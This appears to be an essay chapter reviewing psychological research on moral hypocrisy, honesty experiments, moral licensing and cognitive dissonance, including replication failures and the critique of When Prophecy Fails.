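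People's votes can also be compared with their purchases. In 2008, about 63 percent of California voters approved Proposition 2, which required farmers to give laying hens enough room to turn around and spread their wings. Anyone who objected to cages could already buy cage-free eggs, but these were a small share of the eggs sold, so many people who voted for the measure were probably buying eggs from caged hens.

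Some of these voters may have exaggerated their concern for hens, but a person who cared about hens and wanted to help as many as possible for her money could also vote for the ballot measure and still buy cheaper eggs. A shopper who pays more for cage-free eggs bears the whole extra cost and helps only a few hens, while a successful measure changes conditions on every farm it covers and spreads the cost across everyone who buys eggs. But if a voter kept buying the cheaper eggs when the extra cost was trivial to her, her concern for hens would govern little beyond her vote.

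## Do people keep to the moral standards they profess?

Many professed standards are much easier to keep than a commitment to buy only cage-free eggs for life. Nearly everyone thinks it is right to be fair to strangers, for example. In the 1990s the American psychologist Daniel Batson began testing whether people are fair when fairness requires a small sacrifice and nobody seems to be checking. He concluded that much apparently moral behavior comes from moral hypocrisy, by which he meant wanting to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires.

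### Batson's coin flips

Each participant in Batson's experiments privately assigned one of two tasks to herself and the other to another participant. Correct answers on one task earned raffle tickets, while the other task was dull and earned nothing. The researchers had invented the other participant, and they told the real one that this person would think chance had decided.

In the first experiment of *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), the instructions did not mention morality, and 16 of 20 participants gave themselves the better task. Only one person said afterward that this had been moral.

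In the second experiment, the instructions suggested flipping a coin as a fair way to decide. Ten of the 20 participants flipped one, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. If all ten had obeyed a fair coin, the chance of nine or more winning would have been about 1 percent. About half should have won, which implies that roughly four in five of the losers ignored the result. The sample is tiny, but in the rest of Batson's series 85 to 90 percent of flippers also took the better task.

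In a third experiment, participants could let the experimenter assign the tasks. They were significantly more likely to accept the assignment when it gave them the better task.

This design rules out several innocent explanations. Participants knew of a fair method because the instructions described one, and they had no reputation to protect with the other person, who would never learn how they had decided. Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, tested two more explanations and found no support for either. The first was that people falsified the flip because they weren't thinking enough about social standards. The second was that people who took the better task after flipping rated their conduct as more moral than those who took it without flipping because some of them had honestly won the flip.

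The experiment can't show what people intended when they flipped the coin. Batson thought they wanted credit for flipping but planned to ignore the result if they lost. Other psychologists have suggested that people flip in the hope of getting the better task with a clear conscience, and look for excuses only if they lose. On this reading, people sincerely prefer a fair procedure until it goes against them. Both readings imply that most people who lost the flip didn't keep to fairness, even though it would only have meant doing a dull task.

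Other laboratories have adapted the experiment. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* (2019) describes an online version, used in three studies with 1,151 participants. In *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025), researchers rigged the random draw so that every participant who chose it drew math problems. They therefore knew that anyone who then reported the alternative, a picture-matching game, had cheated by ignoring the draw. These studies vary the coin experiment rather than directly replicate it, so the figure of 85 to 90 percent still depends on small groups tested by one research team.

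### What the mirror changed

Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So*, considered two explanations for how someone can override a coin flip and still think of herself as fair. She might misperceive what she did, for example by deciding afterward that heads had meant she got the better task. Or she might avoid comparing what she did with her standards. Their results favored the second explanation.

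The researchers tested this by seating some participants in front of a mirror, which tends to make people compare themselves with their own standards. Without the mirror, about 85 percent of the people who flipped the coin took the better task. With it, half did, which is what a fair coin would produce. But the effect reversed when the researchers had not first drawn participants' attention to moral standards. Seeing themselves seems to make people act on whatever they already have in mind, which may not be fairness. Small features of a setting can matter a good deal, as being in a hurry did for seminary students in the Good Samaritan study.

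The philosopher Joshua May (2017) argues in *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue* that Batson is too pessimistic about these participants. They believed that nobody would know how they had decided, so they could have skipped the coin and taken the better task instead of fiddling with the flip. May thinks they also had some moral integrity, meaning a motivation to uphold moral principles for their own sake. A purely selfish person might want to seem moral to others, he argues, but only someone who already cares about morality needs to seem moral to herself. Someone who only feared punishment would have no reason to feel guilty in private.

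This argument has a gap, because a person can want to think of herself as fair, just as she wants to think of herself as good-looking, without caring whether the other participant gets the dull task. Perhaps most people have both motives, and May thinks the best explanation is probably a mixture of selfishness and integrity. But if the standard only affects how someone takes the better task, it has little control over what she does to the other person.

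May's argument also depends on the hypocrisy being self-deceptive, and some evidence suggests that it isn't. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports three studies in which 256 participants played a dictator game, where one player decides how to divide money with another. People were willing to let an apparently fair coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result, which suggests they weren't deceiving themselves. Hypocrisy was also more common among people who valued conformity, one of Schwartz's ten basic values, which fits with wanting to look good to others.

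In research described by the British Psychological Society, a distributor could split $10 equally with a recipient or keep $8 and give $2. About two thirds chose the equal split. People who cared more about being moral were more likely to choose it, and their concern with managing their reputation made no difference. However, those people judged the selfish choice more harshly when others made it than when they made it themselves.

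In two preregistered studies with more than 800 participants each, people who considered themselves more moral than average were no fairer in a dictator game and no more trusting or trustworthy in another game. People's opinions of how moral they already are therefore seem to reveal very little about their conduct, though the importance they give to being moral may reveal more.

### Judging oneself and others

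People can also fail to keep a standard by applying it more strictly to everyone else. The psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tested this in an experiment published in 2008. Participants could choose either a short, easy survey or a long series of tedious math and mental rotation problems, supposedly leaving the other task for the next participant, or they could let a computer assign the tasks at random. Schwitzgebel (2008) reports in *Working to Ignore Our Vice* that 93 percent chose the easy task for themselves.

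Participants who had taken the easy task rated how fairly they had acted on a seven-point scale. Another group watched someone else take the easy task and rated that person. People judged the choice fairer when they had made it themselves. But when they had to remember a string of seven digits while answering, they judged their own choice to be as unfair as the same choice by somebody else, according to Northeastern University (2008).

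Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who studies the moral behavior of ethics professors, distinguishes two possible explanations for why people judge themselves leniently. In the first, people automatically see whatever they do as acceptable and justify it afterward, if at all. In the second, they initially judge their own act as they would anyone's, and excusing it takes mental effort. The experiment supports the second explanation, because people stopped excusing themselves when their minds were kept busy. That suggests people do hold the standard they profess and apply it to themselves until they have had time to think. Schwitzgebel worries that reflecting more on past conduct may therefore make people worse judges of it.

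However, a large replication of a closely related experiment did not reproduce its results. In the original, Valdesolo and DeSteno (2007) asked 76 people to estimate how many dots appeared on a screen, then randomly labeled each of them an "overestimator" or an "underestimator." Participants were more forgiving of a selfish choice by a member of their own group than by a member of the other. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024) repeated the procedure online with 610 Americans in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*.

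The tasks were eight minutes of spotting differences between pictures and 20 minutes of hard logic problems. According to *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, by the Association for Psychological Science, participants generally thought that members of the other group had assigned tasks as fairly as they themselves had, and only people who identified strongly with their group favored it. In a second experiment, with 606 Democrats and Republicans, however, people judged their political opponents less fair than members of their own party. The replication tested the effect of groups, not of memorizing digits, so it doesn't refute the 2008 result. But it is a reason to have less confidence in results from the same small-sample tradition.

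People sometimes judge themselves more harshly than they judge others. *Moral Hypercrisy in Close Relationships* (Weiss and Burgmer, 2021) describes experiments in which this happened, for example, when people felt dependent on others or entitled to less. This would be hard to explain if people held moral standards only to look good in their own eyes.

### Cheating a little

In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed that people like money but also like to think of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as they can without changing their opinion of themselves. They can keep that opinion by not thinking about their moral standards, or by describing the act to themselves in a way that makes it seem harmless.

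Their main tool was a set of 20 puzzles. In each, participants had to find the two numbers in a grid that add up to 10, and they earned money for every puzzle they solved. Some handed their work to the researchers, while others destroyed it and reported their own scores. May describes one such study in which people who could not cheat solved 4 puzzles on average and people who could cheat claimed 6. They could have claimed all 20, so on average they took 2 of the 16 extra payments available. Ariely said that many people cheated a little, rather than a few cheating a lot, and that paying substantially more per puzzle did not change this.

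The best-known evidence for the theory was an experiment in which some participants tried to recall the Ten Commandments before working on puzzles, and others recalled ten books they had read in high school. If people cheat by keeping their standards out of mind, a reminder should make cheating harder. When cheating was possible, those who had recalled the commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles on average than those who had recalled books (d = 0.48).

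A large replication did not reproduce this result. In 2018 Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published the combined results of 25 laboratories that followed the same preregistered protocol. In the main analysis, covering 19 of the laboratories and 4,674 people, participants who could cheat claimed 0.11 more puzzles after recalling the commandments than after recalling books. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which rules out a reduction near the original 1.45 with this procedure.

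Another well-known paper that Ariely co-wrote, published in 2012, turned out to contain false data. It claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top instead of at the bottom, based partly on the mileage that customers had reported to a car insurer. In 2020 the same researchers reported that they had failed to reproduce the effect. The next year three behavioral scientists showed on their blog, Data Colada, that the mileages were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000, although real drivers cluster around typical distances. The journal retracted the paper. Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating them. The false data are not evidence about the puzzle experiments, but they are a good reason to look for evidence from other researchers.

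There is a lot of evidence on whether people keep to their moral standards, mostly from economists. In a common experiment, devised by Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi in Switzerland, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the number. A report of 1 to 5 pays that many francs, and a 6 pays nothing. The researchers cannot tell whether any one person lied, but if everyone were honest, each number would be reported about 17 percent of the time. About 35 percent of people reported a 5, and only about 6 percent reported a 6.

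Someone who lies for money has no reason to report a 6, so the people who did so were presumably honest. Only about one in six honest people would roll a 6, so multiplying the share who reported one by six suggests that about 39 percent of participants were completely honest. By a similar calculation, about 20 percent lied as much as possible. The rest lied only partly or under some conditions, and participants reported a 4 much more often than chance would produce.

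Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 such experiments, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. They compared what people gained by lying with the most they could have gained. In the Swiss game, honest reports would earn 2.50 francs on average and a report of 5 earns 5 francs, so lying could add up to 2.50 francs on average. If reports averaged 3.10 francs, people would have gained 0.60 francs by lying, or about a quarter of the maximum. Across all the experiments, people took only about a quarter of what they could have gained, even though nobody could have caught them.

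Philipp Gerlach and colleagues reviewed 565 experiments of several kinds, including puzzles, dice and coin flips. About the same share of people lied about puzzles as about dice, but those who lied about dice lied to a greater degree. Ariely's account, in which many people cheat a little, therefore doesn't apply equally to every task. The review also found more dishonesty in laboratories than in field studies, and strong signs of publication bias in almost all measures.

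People therefore keep to honesty better than the participants in Batson's experiments kept to fairness. Many give up money to tell the truth when lying would be safe. Still, the sums are usually small, and the two reviews differ on whether larger rewards lead to more lying.

The reason for partial lying is less clear. Mazar, Amir and Ariely would say that someone who rolls a 1 and reports a 4 is protecting her opinion of herself. But she might also think that a 4 will look less suspicious to the researchers than a 5. Abeler and colleagues concluded that explaining the results requires both a preference for being honest and a preference for being seen as honest.

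### Does doing good make people behave worse?

Some psychologists have claimed that keeping to a moral standard once makes people less likely to keep to it the next time, an effect they call moral licensing. In the experiment that made the idea popular, published by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller in 2001, participants who had a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were afterward more likely than others to describe a stereotypically male job as better suited to men. In a later experiment by Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong, people who had bought environmentally friendly products shared less money and stole more than people who had bought ordinary ones.

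Moral licensing, the idea that people feel freer to act badly after acting well, has two main explanations. One is that a good deed earns moral credit, which a later selfish act uses up. The other is that a good record changes how a later act looks. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, give the example of a personnel manager who has just objected to racist remarks. He may then feel free to prefer a white applicant to an equally qualified Black one, because he has already established that he isn't a racist.

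If moral licensing were strong, it would limit how far any life project could govern behavior. The more Ruth worked for the housing charity during the week, the less generous she would be to her own tenants and the more selfish she would be at weekends.

Large replications have found smaller moral licensing effects than the early evidence suggested. In 2015 Irene Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.31, and in 2017 Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch found 0.32 across 106 studies. The effect was d = 0.87 in Monin and Miller's original experiment, but d = 0.15 in a replication across many laboratories with 3,134 participants. If half of all participants gave the biased answer, the original effect would mean that about 70 percent of the licensed group and 30 percent of the others gave it, compared with about 54 and 46 percent in the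 replication.

Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues found that people who wrote about their own good traits gave less to charity, but Blanken's team could not reproduce this. Karl Aquino and colleagues used the same writing task and found that it made people more helpful instead.

Kuper and Bott reexamined the data behind both meta-analyses and found some coding errors, one of them large. Mazar and Zhong had mislabeled a standard error as a standard deviation, so Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had recorded effects of 3.2 and 3.5 where the correct figure was about 0.5. After Kuper and Bott corrected the errors and combined results from the same participants, 76 independent effects remained, with an average of d = 0.27.

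Kuper and Bott then corrected for publication bias in two ways. The first method uses the fact that this bias inflates the results of small, imprecise studies the most. Suppose that studies with a standard error of 0.4 find an average effect of 0.60, and studies with a standard error of 0.1 find 0.15. A straight line through these two points reaches zero at a standard error of zero, so a perfectly precise study would be expected to find no effect. Applied to the actual studies, this method gave d = −0.05. The second method estimates how much less likely a study is to be published if its result is not statistically significant, and adjusts the average to match. It gave d = 0.18. Kuper and Bott warn that the first estimate may be too low and the second too high, so the data are consistent with a small effect or none.

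Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, point to another problem with the early reviews, which both counted only studies whose authors expected to find licensing. Yet psychologists have long known of experiments in which one good act leads to another. In a typical "foot-in-the-door" study, researchers make a small request and follow it with a larger one. For instance, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood than people who had not been asked to promote it.

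Ferguson and colleagues analyzed all experiments in which people first did, recalled or imagined something good, a total of 217 effects and 31,242 participants. Licensing, or behaving worse afterward, appeared reliably only in studies that measured bad acts such as cheating, and the effect was small (g = 0.25). It did not appear reliably in studies that measured whether people did less good. In foot-in-the-door studies with charitable requests, the first good act made people more helpful (g = 0.44). So the evidence that doing good leads to more good is at least as strong as the evidence that it leads to bad, although agreeing to a second request from the same sort of cause is a narrow kind of consistency. Ferguson and colleagues say that no existing theory easily explains the whole pattern.

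### Who is watching?

An audience may explain part of the moral licensing effect. In the preprint *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) analyzed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, comparing experiments in which participants were observed with those in which they were not. They predicted in their preregistration that licensing would be stronger under observation.

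| | Average effect (g) | After correcting for publication bias (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Unobserved | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Rotella and colleagues also calculated that the data from observed participants were about nine times more likely if licensing was real than if it was not. The data from unobserved participants were about nine times more likely if there was no licensing effect. Researchers conventionally call evidence of that strength moderate.

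Suppose Ruth volunteers at a food bank on Saturday and refuses to help a colleague move house on Sunday. If she keeps a moral account in her head, she can draw on Saturday's credit whether or not anyone saw her. If she wants to protect her reputation, Saturday's work helps only if her colleagues saw it, because they are then more likely to forgive the refusal. An effect that is large in front of an audience and close to zero without one therefore fits reputation management better than an inner account. Reputation management would also explain why many online replications failed, because people answering alone at a computer have little reason to think anyone is judging them.

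Rotella and colleagues call the evidence on inner motives inconclusive. The 115 experiments were not randomly assigned to have an audience, so those with one may have differed in other ways, such as taking place in a laboratory. Rotella and colleagues also predicted that licensing would be weaker when the second act was unambiguously bad, because a good reputation should be less useful as an excuse, but they found no such difference. An average of zero among unobserved people could also hide opposite effects, if a good deed makes some people feel entitled and others more committed.

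If the effect depends on an audience, people who do good when nobody is looking don't seem, on average, to treat it as permission to behave badly. People whose good deeds are public may be more willing to lapse later because others have seen their good record.

Ferguson and colleagues also looked at the opposite sequence, in 132 effects from 14,443 participants who had first done, recalled or imagined something bad. Those participants did more good afterward than a control group (g = 0.27), and there was no reliable sign that one bad act led to another. This resembles the repair test, because people seem to notice a lapse and respond to it. But the good act in these experiments often has nothing to do with the bad one. Someone who has been disloyal to a friend can give to charity and feel better about herself without doing anything for the friend. In one of Sachdeva's studies, people who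 wrote a story about themselves using words such as "greedy" and "disloyal" said they would donate more to charity than people who used neutral words, though they did not have to pay what they pledged.

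## How do people live with commitments that conflict?

Someone who professes loyalty but betrays a friend cannot remove that conflict by giving to charity. In 1957 the American psychologist Leon Festinger argued that such conflicts cause discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, and that this discomfort pushes people to restore consistency much as hunger pushes them to eat. People feel it when their beliefs contradict one another or when they act against a belief.

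Suppose Ruth, the anti-poverty fundraiser, charges the full market rent to a tenant who can barely pay it. On Festinger's theory, she can reduce the dissonance in four ways:

1. Change the act: she lowers the rent.
2. Change the belief: she decides that rents have little to do with poverty.
3. Add a justification: she tells herself that the income lets her afford to work for a charity.
4. Play the conflict down: she reflects that one apartment hardly matters in a large city.

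Only a lower rent helps the tenant. The other three options make Ruth feel just as consistent, but with them her project has no effect on what she charges. So even if Festinger was right that people need to feel consistent, it wouldn't follow that their commitments govern their behavior.

Festinger thought that dissonance depends on the share of a person's relevant thoughts that conflict with an act, weighted by importance. If D is the total importance of the conflicting thoughts and C that of the supporting ones, the share is D / (D + C). Suppose Ruth gives an importance of 6 to the thought that the rent keeps her tenant poor and 2 to the thought that the building needs repairs. The share is 6/8, or 0.75. Adding a justification with an importance of 4 lowers it to 6/12, or 0.5. If she instead halves the importance she gives her tenant's poverty, it falls to 3/5, or 0.6. These numbers are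 made up, and psychologists have no agreed way of measuring importance. Festinger expected people to change whatever resists change least, which is often an opinion, because they can't undo an act.

### The $1 and $20 experiment

The best-known test of the theory examined what happens to someone's private opinion when he has to say the opposite. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had male students spend an hour putting spools on a tray, taking them off again and giving pegs quarter turns. An experimenter then offered some of them $1 and others $20 (about $200 today) to tell the next participant, a woman secretly working with the researchers, that the tasks had been enjoyable. A control group told no lie. Afterward, an interviewer asked everyone to rate the tasks from −5 (dull) to 5 (enjoyable).

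The control group rated the tasks −0.45 on average and the students paid $20 rated them −0.05, but the students paid $1 rated them 1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was reason enough to tell a small lie, so those students could go on thinking the tasks were dull. In their view, $1 was a poor reason, so the students who accepted it reduced their dissonance by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad.

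The experiment had only 20 students in each group. Festinger and Carlsmith also excluded 11 others, including some who refused to lie or told the woman the truth. Excluding such people can bias a result, because those with the firmest opinions are the most likely to refuse to contradict them and the least likely to change them.

In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem offered another explanation, that people often learn their own opinions by watching what they do, as an observer would. A student who hears himself praise the tasks for a dollar concludes that he must have liked them, without necessarily feeling any discomfort.

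Either explanation makes a match between words and deeds weaker evidence that the words govern the deeds. If people adjust their opinions to fit what they have done, someone who drifted into banking may come to profess a belief in free markets. Her life would look consistent, although the belief played no part in her choice of career.

### A test in 39 laboratories

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money, asking people to write an essay against their own view and reminding only some of them that they were free to refuse. Those who felt free should find it harder to blame the researcher, so they should feel more dissonance and change their view more. In one such experiment in 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect (d = 2.40) with 30 participants. Two meta-analyses of such studies found average effects of 0.81 and 0.51.

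Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, based a preregistered replication on Croyle and Cooper's experiment. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them. In most laboratories, the students were told that their university was considering a large increase in tuition fees, which students generally opposed. One group was reminded that taking part was voluntary and then wrote arguments for the increase. A second group was instructed to write the same kind of arguments and got no reminder. A third group got the reminder but wrote about other topics that the university should look into.

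| Group | Felt free to decline (1–9) | Support for the policy afterward (1–9) | Change since an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued against own view, reminded of choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued against own view, simply instructed | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote on other topics, reminded of choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions (d = −0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04). That rules out an effect close to the earlier averages, at least for this procedure. But students who had argued for the fee increase supported it more than those who had written about something else (d = 0.26). If half of all students were relatively favorable, that difference would mean about 56 percent of those who argued for the increase and 44 percent of the others.

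Students who argued for the policy became more favorable to it but remained firmly against it, at about 2.6 on a nine-point scale. Students who wrote about other topics also became more favorable, by nearly half as much. Their opinions had started near the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to move except upward.

Students who argued against their own view said they felt more conflicted than the others, which Bem's explanation doesn't predict. But among those who had received the reminder, the ones who felt most conflicted ended up least favorable to the policy, the reverse of what one might expect if discomfort drives people to change their opinions. The policy's strongest opponents may have been the most uncomfortable. Vaidis and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to settle what discomfort does. They also couldn't rule out that students persuaded themselves by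 thinking up good arguments, which would require no dissonance.

### The dispute over choice

Several psychologists replied that the experiment hadn't manipulated choice well enough. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that students in the group without a reminder rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalyzed the data by how free each student said she felt instead of by group. Among students who had argued against their own view, only those who reported a high degree of choice brought their opinions into line with the essay.

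In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team that the reanalysis was exploratory and found only a correlation. A student who hated the fee increase might have felt less free while writing in favor of it, and also been less likely to change her mind, without either causing the other. Random assignment to the reminder was meant to rule out such explanations, and the reminder had no effect. The same reanalysis found that among students who wrote on other topics, those who felt freer supported the policy less, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously explain.

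As for the middling ratings, Sleegers and colleagues found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group had felt even freer, and researchers had read those studies as support for the theory. The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that a short unrelated task at the start might have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues replied that if so, dissonance would rarely occur in real life, since people are almost always in the middle of something.

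They also reviewed 104 earlier experiments that used the essay method. The experiments averaged about 17 people per group, and none was preregistered. Reliably detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology takes about 86 people per group, and none of the experiments was that large. So the many published successes are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

The replication team did not claim to have refuted dissonance theory, since they tested only one method. But the parts of the theory their results support are modest. People feel conflicted when they argue against their own view, and afterward their view moves slightly toward what they argued, whether or not they felt free to refuse. Researchers still disagree about why it moves.

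### When Prophecy Fails

The theory owes much of its fame to a story about a doomsday group. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Festinger and two other psychologists, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. According to their book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), no saucer came, and Martin announced that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. They wrote that followers who had avoided publicity now sought it and recruited eagerly.

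In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, uses newly unsealed papers of Festinger's to argue that this account is false. He shows that the group had been recruiting for months. Martin had been claiming since April 1954 that extraterrestrials told her to spread the news, and in September Charles Laughead, a physician and one of her closest followers, announced the prophecy in a UFO magazine. Kelly also compares two visits that *When Prophecy Fails* describes. In early December, Martin and a follower spent more than an hour explaining their beliefs to a cemetery-lot salesman, during a period that the book treats as one of little recruitment. On December 18, after the saucers had failed to arrive at an earlier appointed time, an Air Force sergeant received an hour and a half of similar instruction, which the book presents as a sign of growing zeal.

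The psychologists also influenced what they were supposed to observe. The group treated Riecken, whom they called Brother Henry, as a spiritual authority. On the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. Laughead followed him, and when Riecken asked for help with his doubts, Laughead told him, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". The speech fits dissonance theory well, but Laughead was trying to comfort a man who was pretending. Martin wrote the message calling off the flood only after Riecken had gone back inside and said that his doubts were gone.

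The group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up. She later taught new followers under another name, and the 24 volumes they compiled from her teachings neither defend the prophecy nor promote the explanation she had given for its failure. Kelly also cites studies of other groups, including Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses, in which a failed prophecy did not lead to more recruiting and sometimes reduced it.

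Kelly's evidence badly undermines the book but does less to undermine the idea of dissonance. In *Alarm Bells Went Off*, The Debrief's news report on Kelly's article, the historian Aaron Gulyas points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO beliefs after the prophecy failed. Laughead later suggested that perhaps the followers' spirits had been lifted. Kelly counts this as backing down, but it is also a way of changing a belief to avoid admitting that it was wrong. The group's members seem to have given up the dated prediction, while its leaders kept the larger project that had produced it.

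If people need to resolve conflicts between what they do and what they believe, years of coerced or painful activity should change their attitudes more than five minutes of writing. The preprint *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* compares the replication with studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing, and finds that neither conscription nor hazing produced the attitudes that dissonance theory predicts. Hazing, for example, did not predict greater solidarity. These studies are not laboratory experiments, and the people in them differed in many ways, but they suggest that a person can act against her opinions for a long time without changing them.

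### Keeping commitments apart

People may not need to resolve a conflict between two commitments if they rarely think about both at once. Ruth could think about poverty at the charity and about returns on her property when she sets the rent, and never consider the two together. This compartmentalization resembles what AI researchers call an if-else compromise, where a system pursues one goal in some circumstances and a different goal in others.

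A compartmentalizer and a liar can behave alike, since both profess one thing and do another. Researchers should be able to tell them apart by changing the audience and the setting separately. A liar should drop the pretense when nobody is watching and she has something to gain. A compartmentalizer should act on her commitment in the settings she associates with it, even when she is alone, and neglect it in other settings, even when someone is watching.

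The psychologist Robert Kurzban thinks the structure of the brain makes inconsistency inevitable. In his undated essay *Hypocrisy*, he argues that evolution produced specialized systems with different functions, some of which work against each other. One makes a person want cheeseburgers and another makes her want to be healthy, so her actions over time have several causes and are bound to conflict. In his 2010 book *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*, Kurzban compares the part of the mind that produces speech to a press secretary, who can defend the government more convincingly if she doesn't know everything it does. On this account, a hypocrite may believe what she says because the system that produces her speech has no access to the one behind her actions.

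Kurzban's conclusion doesn't follow from inconsistency alone. He argues that if one unified system produced both words and deeds, they would agree. But a unified person who wanted to keep both her reputation and her money would praise generosity and give nothing. Someone who weighs taste against health in a single calculation might also eat a cheeseburger when she is hungry and a salad when she isn't. To support the press-secretary account, researchers would need to show that people remain ignorant of their own conduct even when they would benefit from knowing about it. They could offer Ruth money for correctly estimating how much of her income she gave away last year. If she were lying about her generosity, the money would give her a reason to tell the truth. If she still overestimated, she would probably be sincere but mistaken. She might simply have a poor memory, so researchers would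 have to check whether she tends to err in her own favor.

### Religious credence and factual belief

In a 2014 paper and his book *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023), the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen offers an account of religion that distinguishes factual belief from an attitude he calls religious credence. A person who factually believes that a stove is hot acts on that belief in any setting, relies on it when she reasons about other things, and drops it if she touches the stove and finds it cold. Religious credence mainly guides people in certain settings, such as worship. It has less influence on their other thinking, and ordinary evidence does little to change it. Van Leeuwen thinks it also helps people express that they belong to a group.

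A 2008 study in Madagascar by Rita Astuti and Paul Harris fits this account. Villagers were more likely to say that some of a dead man's faculties survived if the story they heard mentioned his tomb than if it described his death in a hospital. If a credence is active mostly in religious settings, a person who holds one will do poorly on the extension test. But she may still be sincere. She may pray alone, where there is nobody to impress, and then go to work without thinking about God.

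Financial choices can also distinguish sincere belief from talk. The economist Ned Augenblick and colleagues studied followers of the American broadcaster Harold Camping, who had announced that the world would begin to end on May 21, 2011. Before that date, the researchers offered them a choice between $5 immediately and as much as $500 a few weeks later. Someone who was only pretending to believe would have done better to wait. Nearly all of Camping's followers chose the $5, while members of another Christian denomination were generally willing to wait.

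These followers apparently held the prophecy as a factual belief, since it changed how they handled their money. Martin's followers also acted as if their prophecy were a fact. They removed metal from their clothes for the journey, and Laughead lost his job over his preaching. So Van Leeuwen's distinction may apply to only some religious commitments, and we can't tell from a doctrine's content which attitude a believer has toward it. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that ordinary factual beliefs also depend on context. If he is right, sensitivity to setting is a poor sign that someone holds a special religious attitude.

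### Alief

In 2008 the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler coined the word "alief" for an automatic response that can contradict what a person believes. An alief combines how something appears to the person with a feeling and an urge to act. A visitor to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believes it will hold her, or she wouldn't have stepped onto it, but she still trembles and wants to get off. Gendler also discusses experiments in which the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues let people put a "sodium cyanide" label on a bottle of sugar themselves. Many were then less willing to drink sugar water made from it, though they knew the bottle contained sugar.

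These people weren't lying about the sugar. They gained nothing by hesitating, and they could say that it was silly. Offering people a small payment to drink might distinguish an alief from a hidden belief, since someone who suspected poison would want far more money than someone who merely felt uneasy.

Aliefs matter more when they conflict with values. Suppose Ruth says that poor people deserve the same respect as anyone else, but tenses up when a homeless man sits beside her. If she is insincere, we should expect her to move whenever she has an excuse that hides her reason. If she has an alief, she should be more likely to stay when she has time to think. She should also welcome ways to stop the reaction from affecting her decisions, such as reading rental applications without seeing the applicants.

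Schwitzgebel thinks it would be too generous to say that such a person simply believes in equal respect and also has a contrary reflex. He treats a belief as a broad pattern that includes reactions and habits as well as sincere statements. If Ruth often reacted to poor people as if they were inferior, he would say it was neither quite true nor quite false that she believed in equal respect. His view fits the four tests better than the alief account does. Calling a reaction an alief may explain why Ruth tenses up, but it doesn't mean her commitment governs any more of her behavior.

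### The meat paradox

Many people who say they love animals and don't want them to suffer also eat meat. The psychologists Steve Loughnan, Brock Bastian and Nick Haslam called this the meat paradox. In a 2010 experiment, they gave people either dried beef or nuts and then asked which animals deserved moral concern. Those who had eaten beef chose fewer animals. In later work with Helena Radke, they found that people attributed less of a mind to a cow or a sheep after being reminded that it would be killed for food.

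These results resemble Festinger's second way of reducing dissonance, in which a person changes a belief instead of an act. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, gives another example, a man who convinces himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm animals. But the experiments on meat are fairly small, and since the essay experiment failed to replicate, it would be reasonable to wait for larger ones.

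People can also avoid the conflict by not connecting the meal with the animal. Jonas Kunst and Sigrid Hohle found in 2016 that people were less willing to eat a roast pig when the picture showed its head, and less willing to order from a menu that said "cow" and "pig" instead of "beef" and "pork". This suggests that diners' professed concern for animals is more than talk, because otherwise the word "cow" should make no difference to what they order.

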